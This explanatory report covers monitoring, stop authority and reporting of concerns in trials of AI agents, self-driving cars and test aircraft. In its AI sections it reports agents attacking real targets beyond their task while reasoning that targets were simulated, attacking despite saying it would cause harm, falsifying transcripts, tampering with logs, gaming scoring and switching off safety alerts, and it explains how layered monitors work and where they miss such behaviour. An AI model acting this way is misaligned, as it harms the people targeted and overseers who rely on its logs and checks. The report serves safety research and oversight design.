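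Eighteen minutes is early in an attack that takes a day and a half, but late if the agent does the damage in its first five minutes. The interval between checks matters too. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI checks its most closely monitored work at the end of each turn, which is one stretch of an agent's activity, and whenever the agent condenses its notes. An agent that works for hours within one turn could go a long time between checks, and the company is moving towards a maximum gap of 30 minutes. Somebody also has to be on duty at all hours to read the alerts.

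In live monitoring with blocking, software must approve each action before it runs, so it can prevent harm when no one is watching. But blocking a harmless action by mistake interferes with the test. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and the monitor blocks one harmless action in 1,000, about 63 per cent of runs would have at least one false block (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Some of those agents would fail tasks they could have completed, and the testers would underestimate what the model can do. They might be tempted to loosen the monitor or turn it off for the hardest tasks, where AISI suspects that agents are most likely to break the rules.

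A simpler approach is to block connections by destination, without judging the agent's behaviour. In October 2026, three US agencies recommended that testers restrict agents to a short list of approved network destinations, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This works well if the agent needs few outside resources. But AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and the sites that offer tools are often also where people work on shared software. If such a site is on the list, staff still need a way to tell a download from an attack.

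After its incident, AISI decided to control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations as they run, and design them on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. The new approach to design includes checking that each task can be solved by the intended route. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it made the changes. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

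Blocking suits the few actions that could do serious harm immediately and that the test does not require, such as sending email to strangers. Live alerts suit behaviour that a person has to interpret and that develops slowly enough for that person to step in. Only searches after the test can find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had written a rule for, and testers can turn what they find into rules for the next test.

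### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful runs are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 95 per cent of harmful runs and 2 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless runs. Staff receive 2,093 alerts, of which 95, or about 4.5 per cent, are real.

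The base rate, or the share of runs that are harmful, can matter more than the quality of the monitor. The table shows the same imaginary monitor applied to the two sets of runs for which AISI and Anthropic published figures.

| Set of runs | Harmful runs | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 100,000 | 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| AISI, July 2026: 122 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 81% |
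| Anthropic's review: 141,000 | 3 | 2.9 | 2,820 | 0.1% |

The counts of harmful runs include only those that people found, so the true rates may be higher, but the two evaluations still differ greatly. Staff could have treated every alert on AISI's evaluation as probably real, whereas on Anthropic's they would have opened about 990 alerts for each real one. An organisation that tries out its monitor on unusually risky tests and then uses it on all tests will find that a much smaller share of alerts are real, even though the software has not changed.

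If each of the 2,093 alerts in the illustration takes 15 minutes to check, one full-time reviewer needs 523 hours, or about 13 weeks, to check them all. That reviewer finds a real case about once every five and a half hours. Somebody who closed every alert without opening it would be right 95 per cent of the time, and might not learn of the mistakes for weeks. Like Mackworth's volunteers, who missed rare signals on a blank dial, these reviewers learn from experience to expect nothing, though in their case it is because the signals are constant and rarely mean anything.

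Tired reviewers are likely to ask for fewer alerts, and engineers can oblige by making the monitor less sensitive. If this cuts the false alarm rate to 0.2 per cent and the detection rate to 70 per cent, staff get about 270 alerts, a far more manageable load, and 26 per cent of them are real. But they also miss 30 harmful runs instead of 5. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many harmful runs to let through, so the test lead should make that decision openly and write it down, rather than leave it to the people most bothered by the alerts.

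Adding a second monitor can work better than making the first one less sensitive. If a second monitor with the same accuracy checked the 2,093 alerts, and its errors were independent of the first's, it would flag 90 of the real ones and 40 of the false ones. People would then read 130 alerts, 69 per cent of them real, but ten harmful runs would be missed instead of five.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system built on this principle. First, simple classifiers check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI accepts false alarms at this stage so that it misses less. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer flags. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records, and its findings determine whether the system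 alerts a person. The most closely monitored runs go straight to the AI reviewer.

OpenAI also sends on a random 5 per cent of the activity that the first layer did not flag. A random sample can reveal common mistakes but is likely to miss rare ones. In the illustration, the monitor leaves about 97,900 runs unflagged, 5 of which are harmful. Reviewers who checked 5 per cent of the unflagged runs would read about 4,900 and have about a one in four chance of finding a harmful one.

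### When an AI reads the logs

People cannot read all the transcripts, so they ask AI models to read most of them. The second check in the calculation above helped because its errors were independent of the first monitor's, but two AI reviewers that read the same misleading text may well make the same mistake.

The institute's researchers found good reason to worry about this when they investigated the most serious run. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), they recreated the run's key moments in a simulation with no internet access. Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning, on poor grounds, that the real people it was targeting were simulated. For example, it inferred that the owner of a software project was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too.

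In July the model wrote that it was in a simulation, although the people involved were real. A reviewer who follows that reasoning will excuse every harmful step on the grounds that the target is fake and nobody gets hurt. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident at the company, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions seem justified. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

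Other transcripts contain no warning. Depending on the model, agents in the simulation reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked. An agent's actions are therefore a better guide than its written reasoning. A monitor that searched for second thoughts or admissions would have missed at least four in ten attacks, even with the model that reasoned about harm most often.

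The same experiments suggest that pausing a run to question the agent would not settle a doubtful case, because an agent can answer correctly and still attack. A correct answer is therefore no reason to let the run continue. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's notes, all indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to continue its task, it attacked in every sample they observed. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they had answered that doing so would cause harm.

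The investigation at OpenAI had different limits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, all extremely long. If they had divided the transcripts among themselves and read for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

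The AI classifier was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the automated scoring from attempts to tamper with logs, so Wijk and colleagues merged the two categories. They also took a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages to be the name of a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. Outsiders who are new to the material and use software to read most of it can easily base their account on a mistake like that.

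The records were not wholly reliable. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and the investigators found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also weakened and switched off alerts from an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts*, 2026).

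Testers can reduce these risks by keeping some records where the agent can't access them. A network log on a separate machine will show a connection whatever the agent writes in its transcript, and network traffic exposed the agent in July. The US agencies also recommend attacking one's own monitors to see what gets past them, and having a policy for shutting down when a monitor fails. AISI has released Transect, a tool that lets evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Requiring reviewers to identify the command behind each claim in an AI summary will catch some claims that have none.

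### What people learn by watching the same system

People are poor at watching a reliable machine for long periods, and they cannot read a million lines of log. They are much better at learning how a system tends to behave when they work with it every day. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-week trial of a self-driving shuttle that took elderly and disabled passengers between two housing communities and a medical centre. Over the weeks, the four safety operators who took turns on board recognised patterns in the shuttle's faults and began to take over before the trouble started.

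Many of the faults occurred at particular places. In cold weather, the shuttle's laser sensors could mistake steam from manholes for a solid object, which made the vehicle brake and accelerate repeatedly. An operator who knew the route could switch to manual control before reaching the steam. In other places, the shuttle tended to lose its positioning signal and stop abruptly. One such emergency stop threw a standing passenger off balance and caused minor injuries.

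The shuttle's manufacturer would not release its operating data, so nobody can say how many incidents the operators prevented or missed. The operators knew from experience where to expect trouble, but they also needed to see the shuttle's status, and the screen showing the positioning status was above their heads, where they could not read it while watching the road. If an operator switched back to autonomous mode without realising that the positioning had failed, the shuttle could brake hard or turn sharply.

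The operators had advantages that a reviewer of AI agents usually lacks. They rode in the same vehicle on the same route, saw plenty of normal driving, and found out within seconds whether a worry was justified. A reviewer who opens one alert from a cyber test and the next from a coding task sees only fragments of each, and may never learn how either turned out.

Test leads could give their reviewers some of the same advantages. They could assign each reviewer to one evaluation for several weeks, have them read a few ordinary runs from start to finish, and tell them the outcome of every alert they escalated. Reviewers would then know, for example, that agents on a certain range normally download tools in the first hour and make no outside connections after that. An outside connection on the second night would look wrong to them even if no rule covered it. This approach takes more staff time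 per alert than a shared queue, and it becomes harder each time a new model arrives that behaves differently.

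## Stopping a test and allowing it to resume

A safety operator who sees a pedestrian ahead brakes without asking anyone. Halting a whole trial is harder, because it takes other people's time and money, and the person calling the halt may not be sure that anything is wrong. Stop authority is the recognised right to halt a trial without asking permission. It is of little use unless the test lead has settled beforehand who holds it, which events require a stop, what words people use to call one, and what state the system is left in.

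### What to settle before a trial

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft, the wingman, into formation behind a lead aircraft flown by a human pilot. The wingman stands in for a drone, but it carries a safety pilot, who can take over at any time, and a test engineer, who switches the network on and off.

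The people in both aircraft and at the ground station can each stop this test for safety reasons. The safety pilot has the final say, because that pilot should be able to see the lead aircraft at all times, while the lead pilot may lose sight of the wingman. Starting is more restricted, as the engineer on board switches on the network only after the control room has chosen the manoeuvre. This makes sense because starting by mistake can destroy an aircraft, while stopping by mistake usually just wastes some time. It also suggests that the test should stop when one person calls for it, even if another wants to carry on.

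Few people can estimate a small probability while something is going wrong, so a test lead should list the events that require a stop. In the planned flight, the safety pilot takes control if other traffic comes near and keeps it until the traffic has moved away. If conditions go beyond what the planners foresaw, both pilots take control and end the test. The safety pilot should also end the test if distracted or possibly unwell. Separate software hands control to the safety pilot if the wingman exceeds set limits on speed, roll or other movements.

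Some conditions become dangerous only if they last. The wingman may be able to cross the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft's engines quickly, but should not stay in it. Hobbs and colleagues also want the safety pilot to intervene after losing sight of the lead aircraft for long enough that a collision is possible. They do not give a time, but a test lead could calculate one from the plan, which limits the closing speed to 10 feet per second when the aircraft are 100 to 300 feet apart. Planners measure that distance between points inside the two aircraft, so when it is 100 feet, only about 50 feet separate the wingman's nose from the lead aircraft's tail. At the maximum closing speed, the wingman could cover that in five seconds. If the safety pilot had to intervene after two seconds without sight of the lead aircraft, there would be three seconds left to act.

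A time limit also lets people end a test without having to argue that it is dangerous. In June 1966, an F-104 fighter drifted into an XB-70 bomber while several aircraft flew in close formation for photographs. Two test pilots died. The crews had planned to hold the formation for 30 minutes but extended it to 45, according to *Lessons of History*, Merlin's NASA presentation on three accidents. With a firm limit, any pilot could have left the formation after 30 minutes because the time was up.

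The words for a stop should be short and hard to mistake for conversation. American military pilots call "knock it off" to make every aircraft stop manoeuvring, and "terminate" to end one engagement while others continue. The caller doesn't have to give a reason until everyone is safe. A team also needs a call for a pause, such as "stand by", for when someone is merely confused. Whoever controls the system should repeat the call so the person who made it knows it got through.

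Stopping a test involves different things for different systems. A car can pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so somebody or something must take control of it. In the test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, control passes to the safety pilot by default if the switching equipment fails. The pilot's display also has to show correctly whether the pilot or the computer is in control, because a pilot who wrongly thinks the computer is still flying may leave the aircraft uncontrolled. Ending an AI agent's run does not withdraw messages the agent has already sent or remove code it has put on someone else's machine, so staff also need a plan for cleaning up.

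### How likely harm has to be

A simple rule shows how little evidence should be enough for a stop. Let *p* be the probability that continuing will cause harm, *C* the cost of stopping and *H* the cost of the harm. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and stopping costs *C*. Stopping is therefore cheaper whenever

*p* > *C* ÷ *H*.

If a stop costs $5,000 in lost test time and an accident would cost $5 million, the operator should stop the test when the chance that continuing will cause the accident is more than 5,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or one in 1,000. The operator should therefore stop well before an accident seems likely.

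The rule's threshold is correct only if stopping is safe and prevents all of the harm. If a stop would prevent only half of the expected harm, the threshold doubles to 0.2 per cent. If sudden braking in traffic has a 0.05 per cent chance of causing an equally bad crash, the threshold rises to 0.15 per cent. The rule also requires putting a monetary value on the harm, which has to include harm to bystanders as well as what the company would pay. A company that put the cost of a fatal accident at $50 million would have a threshold of 0.01 per cent.

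Whether to stop also depends on the period over which the risk is counted. Suppose a fault has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing the $5 million accident in each hour of testing, and 100 hours remain. An operator who considers one hour at a time will always find the risk below the 0.1 per cent threshold. But the chance of an accident over all 100 hours is about 1 per cent, which makes the expected cost about $50,000. If one $5,000 stop would allow engineers to fix the fault, the test lead should call it immediately.

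A brief pause is justified at a much lower probability of a problem than ending the test is. If ten minutes of checking costs $200, the pause is worthwhile even when the chance of a problem is one in 25,000, assuming that the check would find it. People can therefore reasonably call a pause over a reading that just looks odd, and decide afterwards whether to end the test.

These figures are the organisation's costs, and an operator's own can be very different. Suppose a needless stop earns the operator a reprimand they would pay $500 to avoid, and an accident would cost them $50,000 in lost earnings. Their personal threshold is 500 ÷ 50,000, or 1 per cent, which is ten times the organisation's. At a risk of 0.5 per cent they will carry on, so the organisation takes on an expected loss of $25,000 to save $5,000. Fear of prosecution, which the operator in Tempe faced, lowers the personal threshold,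 but an operator who has never seen a crash may not give it much thought.

Blaming operators for needless stops is especially harmful because nearly all correct stops look needless afterwards. If operators stop whenever the risk of an accident is 0.1 per cent, about 999 of every 1,000 stopped tests could have continued without one. A test lead who criticises an operator for one of those stops is punishing them for following the rule. Organisations could reduce the pressure not to stop by planning for a certain number of stops, so that the lost hours do not count against the crew or the team's schedule.

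### Waiting in order to collect data

Hobbs and colleagues list stopping a test early as a hazard. A safety pilot who takes over while the network is still flying safely ends the manoeuvre and loses the data. Pilots may then have to repeat the flight, which exposes them to its risks again. Hobbs and colleagues propose briefing the safety pilot on the automatic safety limits before every test, so that the pilot knows which situations the software should handle.

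In October 2024, Business Insider published accounts from current and former Tesla test drivers, most of them anonymous. Some said the company had trained them to let its driving software continue as long as possible before taking over. The reasoning was that engineers could not see a mistake if the driver corrected it too soon. These drivers also described close calls with other road users.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the cost of the extra risk. Suppose that waiting one more second adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash that costs $5 million. Each wait then has an expected cost of $500, so the data it yields must be worth more than that to justify it. A driver who waits 20 times a shift, for 250 shifts a year, would have about a 39 per cent chance of causing such a crash within the year (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Much of the risk falls on cyclists and other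 drivers who never agreed to take part, while the company gets the data.

Flight testers have safer ways to let a system continue. The planned formation flight keeps the wingman well within the aircraft's limits, so the safety pilot has room to recover it. The lead can also be simulated at first, with its position sent to a real wingman, so that a late takeover cannot make the two collide. Car companies can use dummies on a closed course, or have the driver take over early and let the software continue in simulation. The simulation relies on guesses about how other road users would have reacted, so it gives weaker evidence than a road test. That may justify many more simulated runs, but it does not justify asking a driver to delay taking over near a real cyclist.

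### How a spoken warning fails

A person who decides that a test should stop often has to tell someone else, because the controls are in another person's hands. The method that Hobbs and colleagues used, called Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, examines each command or message in a system. Analysts ask what would happen if it were missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or too long or short. For safety concerns that the lead pilot speaks over the radio to the wingman's crew, the answers include:

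| How the warning fails | Possible cause | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The speaker does not recognise the danger, or does not know that others need the information | Train people to recognise unsafe situations, or keep them in contact with someone who can |
| Too early | The speaker raises something before it is relevant | Say so, then repeat it at the right time |
| Too late | The speaker notices late, or the message takes too long to arrive | The receiver keeps the flight safe and follows a backup plan |
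| Too short | The speaker leaves out necessary detail | The receiver asks for more |
| Too long | The speaker includes unnecessary detail, which distracts people and can block other messages | Brief everyone on how to communicate before take-off |
| Lost in transmission | The radio drops out | Test the radios before take-off, and have a backup plan |

The analysis covers too much talk as well as too little. A warning about something trivial can distract both pilots and keep an important message off the radio. This is one reason for using short standard calls, which leave time for others to speak.

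However, the list attributes silence only to ignorance or broken equipment. It omits the case of someone who sees the danger, has a working radio and still says nothing. The remedies, mainly briefings and radio checks, would do little for that person. The analysis also includes a step for the ground station to confirm the wingman's position reports, but none for confirming spoken concerns. Someone who raises a concern and gets no answer cannot tell whether the crew understood it, disagreed with it or never heard it.

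### The loss of the X-31

Several of these failures occurred within a few minutes on 19 January 1995, when NASA's Dryden research centre in California lost an X-31. This was an experimental German-American jet that could manoeuvre at angles where ordinary aircraft lose control. Its computers used airspeed to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. They got the airspeed from a pitot tube, a probe on the nose that measures air pressure and gives false readings if ice blocks it.

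In 1993, engineers had replaced the X-31's heated probe with an unheated one that was more accurate at steep angles. They left the heater switch in the cockpit without labeling it as inoperative. In *Breaking the Mishap Chain*, Merlin, Bendrick and Holland (2012) recount that the notice explaining the change was never sent and was later found on its author's computer. At the time of the accident, four of the five active X-31 pilots thought the heater still worked.

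Merlin and colleagues count about 150 earlier flights with the unheated probe, all without trouble. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 24-07* (2024) gives more than 300, perhaps because it counts every flight since the switch to the unheated probe, including those for which mechanics had put the heated one back. The newsletter draws on a talk by David Webber, a former X-31 test conductor who was taking notes in the control room on the day of the accident.

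Specialists divide the work in a flight-test control room. In the layout Webber showed, engineers for propulsion, structures, flight controls and other systems sit near the project managers, who represent the people who want the data. The test conductor runs the flight and talks to the pilot. An engineer who knows something vital about the aircraft therefore depends on the conductor, who may be busy, to pass it on to the pilot.

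The pilot, Karl-Heinz Lang, was making the third flight of the day and the last planned for that aircraft. The team considered the flight low-risk. Lang noticed moisture in the air, told the conductor that he had switched on the heater, and asked for a reminder to switch it off later. An engineer in the control room said that the heater was not connected. The conductor waited for the manoeuvre to finish before asking about this, and the engineer repeated what he had said. Lang heard none of the exchange because his radio was on another frequency.

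As Lang prepared for his last manoeuvre, his display showed an airspeed of 207 knots, which was impossible at that angle and power setting. He suspected ice but trusted the heater to deal with it, and he completed the manoeuvre. During the landing checklist, the conductor finally told him about the heater: "we think it may not be hooked up". Four seconds after Lang's sarcastic reply, an alarm sounded, and the aircraft began to pitch up and down more and more violently. He ejected and survived with serious back injuries. The aircraft crashed within a quarter of a mile of an occupied house.

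The warning came too late, and it told Lang about the heater but not what to do. The X-31 had a button that made the computers use fixed settings that did not depend on airspeed. Pressing it at any time before he lost control would have saved the aircraft. A full warning would have told him that his airspeed reading might be wrong and that he should select the fixed settings.

*X-31's loss*, a NASA newsletter article by Levine, reports that staff in the control room saw the airspeed and altitude disagree but did not tell the whole room. The chief engineer, John Bosworth, could not make out through the static what Lang was saying about the heater. Bosworth later said he should have called a stand-by so that everyone could clearly state what was happening. Dana Purifoy, flying alongside in a chase plane, heard only the control room's half of the conversation.

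Webber recalled that the team already knew the pilot's microphone was poor but had not thought it important enough to fix. A test that relies on spoken warnings should not start if a poor microphone makes the speaker hard to hear. A poor microphone may be tolerable if a flight has an automatic alarm for every serious fault, and the X-31 team thought their flight did. They believed the computers would detect false airspeed data, but the computers could only compare two sets of readings, and both came from the same probe.

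A stand-by would have cost little compared with losing the aircraft, which Merlin's presentation puts at about $80 million. Even a $5,000 pause would have been worthwhile to avoid a one in 16,000 chance of that loss, without counting the danger to Lang and to people on the ground. But a pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to work out that Lang should press the button. The manual had no procedure for selecting the fixed settings without an alarm, and the pilots had not trained for it.

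Ending the test would not have prevented the loss of control either, because Lang had already finished his last manoeuvre and was flying back to land when it happened. The ice was still on the probe, and the computers were still using its readings. The test team needed a stop procedure that specified which control settings the pilot should use on the return flight.

### Why people with the right to stop do not use it

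The X-31 team's policy was that anyone could speak up at any time. Merlin and colleagues thought some people had still hesitated, perhaps out of deference or because junior staff did not expect their seniors to take them seriously, but they based this on the control-room transcript rather than on anything the staff told them. They also pointed to tiredness and complacency at the end of an undemanding flight, the team's seventh in two days. The accident board concluded that the control-room staff had not caused the accident, given their training and knowledge, but noted that their failure to call a pause did not fit the policy the team had described.

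In Merlin's account, deference also contributed to the loss of a B-1A bomber in August 1984. The commander had less than 14 hours in the B-1, while the co-pilot was perhaps the most experienced B-1 pilot in the world. The pilot moved the wings forward in one continuous motion despite advice to do it in stages. The crew did not shift fuel to keep the aircraft balanced, and they ignored an important warning light after seeing many minor ones during the flight. Nobody in the control room was watching, because the engineers had turned away from their charts to discuss data from earlier manoeuvres, and nobody else who could have called a stop spoke up. One pilot died and two other people were injured.

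Sometimes people raise a doubt and then persuade one another to dismiss it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the right to stop any job they thought unsafe. On 20 April 2010, a test of whether the well was sealed showed pressure where there should have been none. The crew discussed the reading, accepted a mistaken explanation that it was harmless, and continued working. The well blew out that night and 11 people died. If a written rule had required the crew to stop at any reading above zero until an engineer on shore had explained it, less would have depended on the judgement of people who were keen to finish.

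A worker with a deadline can agree with a stop-work policy and still see every stop as a failure to do the job. Weber and colleagues titled their 2018 study of stop-work decisions *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. Uber's test operators had a similar problem when they were tired. According to the NTSB, the company reminded managers by email in February 2018 that operators who felt too tired to drive could go home without punishment, but operators depended on the managers to pass this on. The operator in Tempe was paid by the hour, so going home early might have cost her wages even if nobody disciplined her.

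Workers can lose their jobs as well as wages when a halt is long. Uber grounded its test fleet on the night of the Tempe crash, closed the Tempe site two months later, and dismissed the employees there on 1 June 2018. Test-site workers who hear of this have a reason to keep quiet about a fault that might ground the fleet. An organisation could weaken that reason by promising, before any halt, to keep paying its crews during a safety halt and to give them other work, such as reviewing recordings.

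Training can help people speak up to a superior, but it will not change what happens to them afterwards. A test lead can influence that by thanking, in front of the crew, anyone who calls a needless stop, and by calling some stops personally. If a site has run for months without a stop, the test lead should find out whether the tests have been unusually safe or the crew thinks stopping is forbidden.

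### Conditions for restarting

It usually takes much longer to make a test safe to resume than to stop it. The UK AI Security Institute ended its July runs within an hour of the alert, but couldn't resume most of its evaluations for about two months. The pressure to restart grows with each idle week, so it helps to agree on restart conditions before a trial begins, when nobody is losing money yet.

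After a brief stop, the system mainly needs to be in a safe position when someone switches it back on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an engineer who turns off the wingman's collision-avoidance software during a flight and turns it on again when the wingman is already too close to the lead aircraft. The software might then have no safe command to give, so they want the control panel to check the distance and warn the engineer before the software comes back on. A car needs a similar check after a takeover, since it may now be in the wrong lane or facing a situation its software cannot handle.

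After an accident or an unexplained event, the people in charge also need to know what went wrong and whether the repair works. A narrow physical cause can make this quicker. The X-31 accident board recommended modifying the remaining aircraft so that one failed part could not cause the same loss, and improving the procedures for telling everyone about changes. That aircraft flew at the Paris Air Show in June 1995, less than five months after the crash.

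Uber's self-driving division took nine months, because the crash had exposed faults in its software, its supervision of operators and its management. The company carried out an internal review and hired outside consultants to examine its safety culture. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018, under much tighter limits than before:

| | Before the crash, in Tempe | After the restart, in Pittsburgh |
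|---|---|---|
| Route | 11.2 miles | One-mile loop near the company's headquarters |
| Speed | 45 mph at the crash site | No more than 25 mph |
| Operators in the car | One | Two |
| Volvo's own safety systems | Off in autonomous mode | Always on |

Uber also barred passengers from the test cars, although it had already stopped carrying them in November 2017.

The lower speed gave operators much more room for error. At the same braking force of 0.7 g, a car needs about 30 feet to stop from 25 mph, compared with 97 feet from 45 mph. The NTSB judged that keeping Volvo's emergency braking available added a layer of protection and reduced the risk of testing. The emergency braking does not depend on the operators' attention, which matters on a monotonous one-mile loop that a car at 25 mph could complete 50 times before the operator's two-hour break.

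A short loop is a good place to test a repair, but it provides little evidence about other roads because every lap covers the same few junctions. The company therefore needs to make a separate decision, with its own conditions, each time it wants to add streets or raise the speed. Its internal review recommended that software pass offline tests and a set of closed-track tests before it went on the road. A test lead could apply the same requirement to every expansion and return to the previous limits if a serious fault appeared.

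Not every improvement can be finished before a restart. Uber began to set up a safety management system, a company-wide method for finding and controlling risks. In May 2019, five months after tests resumed, its head of operational safety told investigators that the full system could take four or five years. Keeping every car parked for that long would be unreasonable, but a company can also easily use ongoing work as an excuse for delay. Whoever approves the restart should state which changes must be complete before the first drive, which can follow, and by what date. If a change misses its later deadline, testing should stop again.

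Someone outside the test lead's chain of command should have to approve the restart. Uber gave its new operational safety team this kind of independence. The team reported to the head of safety and was separate from both the developers and the people who ran the tests. An independent team also needs the power to refuse a restart, because the test lead can ignore advice.

Webber argues that test programmes should also schedule pauses when nothing has gone wrong. By 1995, several of the people who knew the X-31 best had moved to other projects. Their replacements knew only what someone had written down, and the manual did not mention the dead heater switch. He recommends stopping to check and update the documents before the pace of flying increases or experienced staff leave. Nobody has to make an accusation to get such a pause. A new test conductor who compared the cockpit with the manual,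 switch by switch, could have found out about the heater before takeoff.

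## Reporting a concern and getting a decision

Many concerns do not justify halting a trial immediately. If a test car brakes a little late behind cyclists and the operator has time to take over, the crew can avoid cyclists for the rest of the drive and describe the problem properly once they have parked. But until somebody decides what to do about the concern, the rest of the fleet keeps driving, just as it would if they had decided to carry on.

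### What the usual routes keep and lose

The quickest way to report something is an event tag, a mark that the crew puts on the vehicle's recording. Uber's operators tagged errors and near misses on the car's tablet, according to the NTSB. Engineers can use a tag to find the exact second, with the speed and sensor readings, but they can't learn from it what the operator was afraid of.

Some companies also flag takeovers. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, flags every one and may replay it in simulation to see what the truck would have done otherwise, according to its *Driverless Safety Report* (2025). If an operator sees a truck pass too close to someone on the hard shoulder but has no time to react, there is no takeover to flag.

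In a debrief, a supervisor can ask questions and hear doubts that are hard to enter on a tablet. Uber's operators had a debrief after each shift, usually for 10 to 15 minutes. The Tempe operators worked in ten teams of about 25, so if a whole team shared a 15-minute debrief, each person would have had about 36 seconds. The late shift ended at 2:30 in the morning, when few people want a meeting to run longer. Unless the supervisor wrote down what an operator said, there was no record of it.

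A ticket is a numbered entry in the software that engineers use to track their work. It shows a problem's history and who is working on it. But engineers tend to close a ticket when they have changed the code, even if nobody has decided whether the cars should use the affected street in the meantime.

Many companies combine these routes. In Espinosa's *Building a safety culture*, the truck operations manager at Kodiak AI says crews put ordinary problems in an end-of-run report and raise safety-critical ones with fleet managers immediately. A software team then reviews the run event by event, and staff from several departments discuss each week's driving. These reviews give engineers a chance to spot a safety-critical problem that the crew thought was ordinary, though perhaps not until after the next day's drives.

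A safety hotline or online form lets people report a concern without going through their supervisor. Aurora's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022) describes a hotline open to employees, contractors and vendors. Some hotlines accept anonymous reports, which protects the reporter but makes it harder to ask them questions. Anonymity is also weak in a crew of two, because the time and place of an event identify both members.

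A safety hotline needs a deadline for handling reports as well as someone to receive them. In May 2022 someone claiming to work for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, wrote to a California regulator. According to The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*, the writer alleged that one internal safety report had gone unprocessed for at least six months. Smart Cities Dive noted that The Wall Street Journal could not verify that the writer was an employee. Cruise pointed to an internal survey of some 2,000 staff, 94 per cent of whom agreed that safety was a top priority, according to InsideEVs. Both could be true, because people can believe that their company values safety while a report goes unprocessed. A list of open reports, showing how long each had been open, would have been better evidence than the survey.

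### What safety drivers told researchers

*Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest account of how safety drivers report concerns. It draws on interviews with 26 safety drivers in China, held by voice call between March and July 2022 and lasting about an hour each. The drivers had worked for eight companies, and nine had left the job. The researchers found them through professional groups, social media and personal contacts, then sorted their answers into themes.

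Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly. One explained that drivers may share the blame for an accident if they take over just before it, but have failed to do their job if they don't take over. Another driver's company held experienced drivers responsible for accidents involving the newcomers they trained. Chinese law also held the driver liable for a traffic violation even when the software caused it. One driver said his company would pay some compensation but could not restore the points on his licence.

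The drivers also felt they were taking risks that other people had created. One almost hit an obstacle while trying out a car that a remote engineer said he had fixed. Another described a software update with many strange problems that the engineers could not explain. Developers did not have to ride in the test cars, and Chu and colleagues think this may have weakened the developers' sense of responsibility. Kodiak encourages its engineers to ride along regularly, which should at least make it easier for a driver to show them a fault.

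Drivers cared a great deal about what happened after they reported something. One was pleased when a problem disappeared within days. Another had reported the same fault at the same intersection several times, saw no change, and concluded that "they just don't want to pay much attention to me". The engineers may have judged the fault harmless, or spent weeks trying and failing to fix it, and a two-line reply would have explained this to the driver.

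Other drivers held back because they had little technical knowledge. One was afraid of looking incompetent by asking a manager about simple problems. Another usually waited until he was absolutely certain before saying what he thought was wrong with the car. This is the wrong standard for a test driver, because by the time he is certain, the car may have repeated the mistake many times.

Interviews like these are useful for finding out what kinds of problem exist. If one driver in ten had a certain experience, a random sample of 26 would have about a 94 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.94). Interviews are much less useful for estimating how common a problem is. Two-thirds of the drivers interviewed felt unfairly treated, but even with a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to more than four-fifths. This sample was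 not random, and the researchers did not interview the engineers, who might have remembered the unanswered reports differently.

Chu and colleagues also suspected that some drivers did not want to admit neglecting their duty. Few said that their attention faded during a drive, despite laboratory evidence that it usually does. Part of the reason may be that they drove on busy city streets, typically for no more than an hour at a time.

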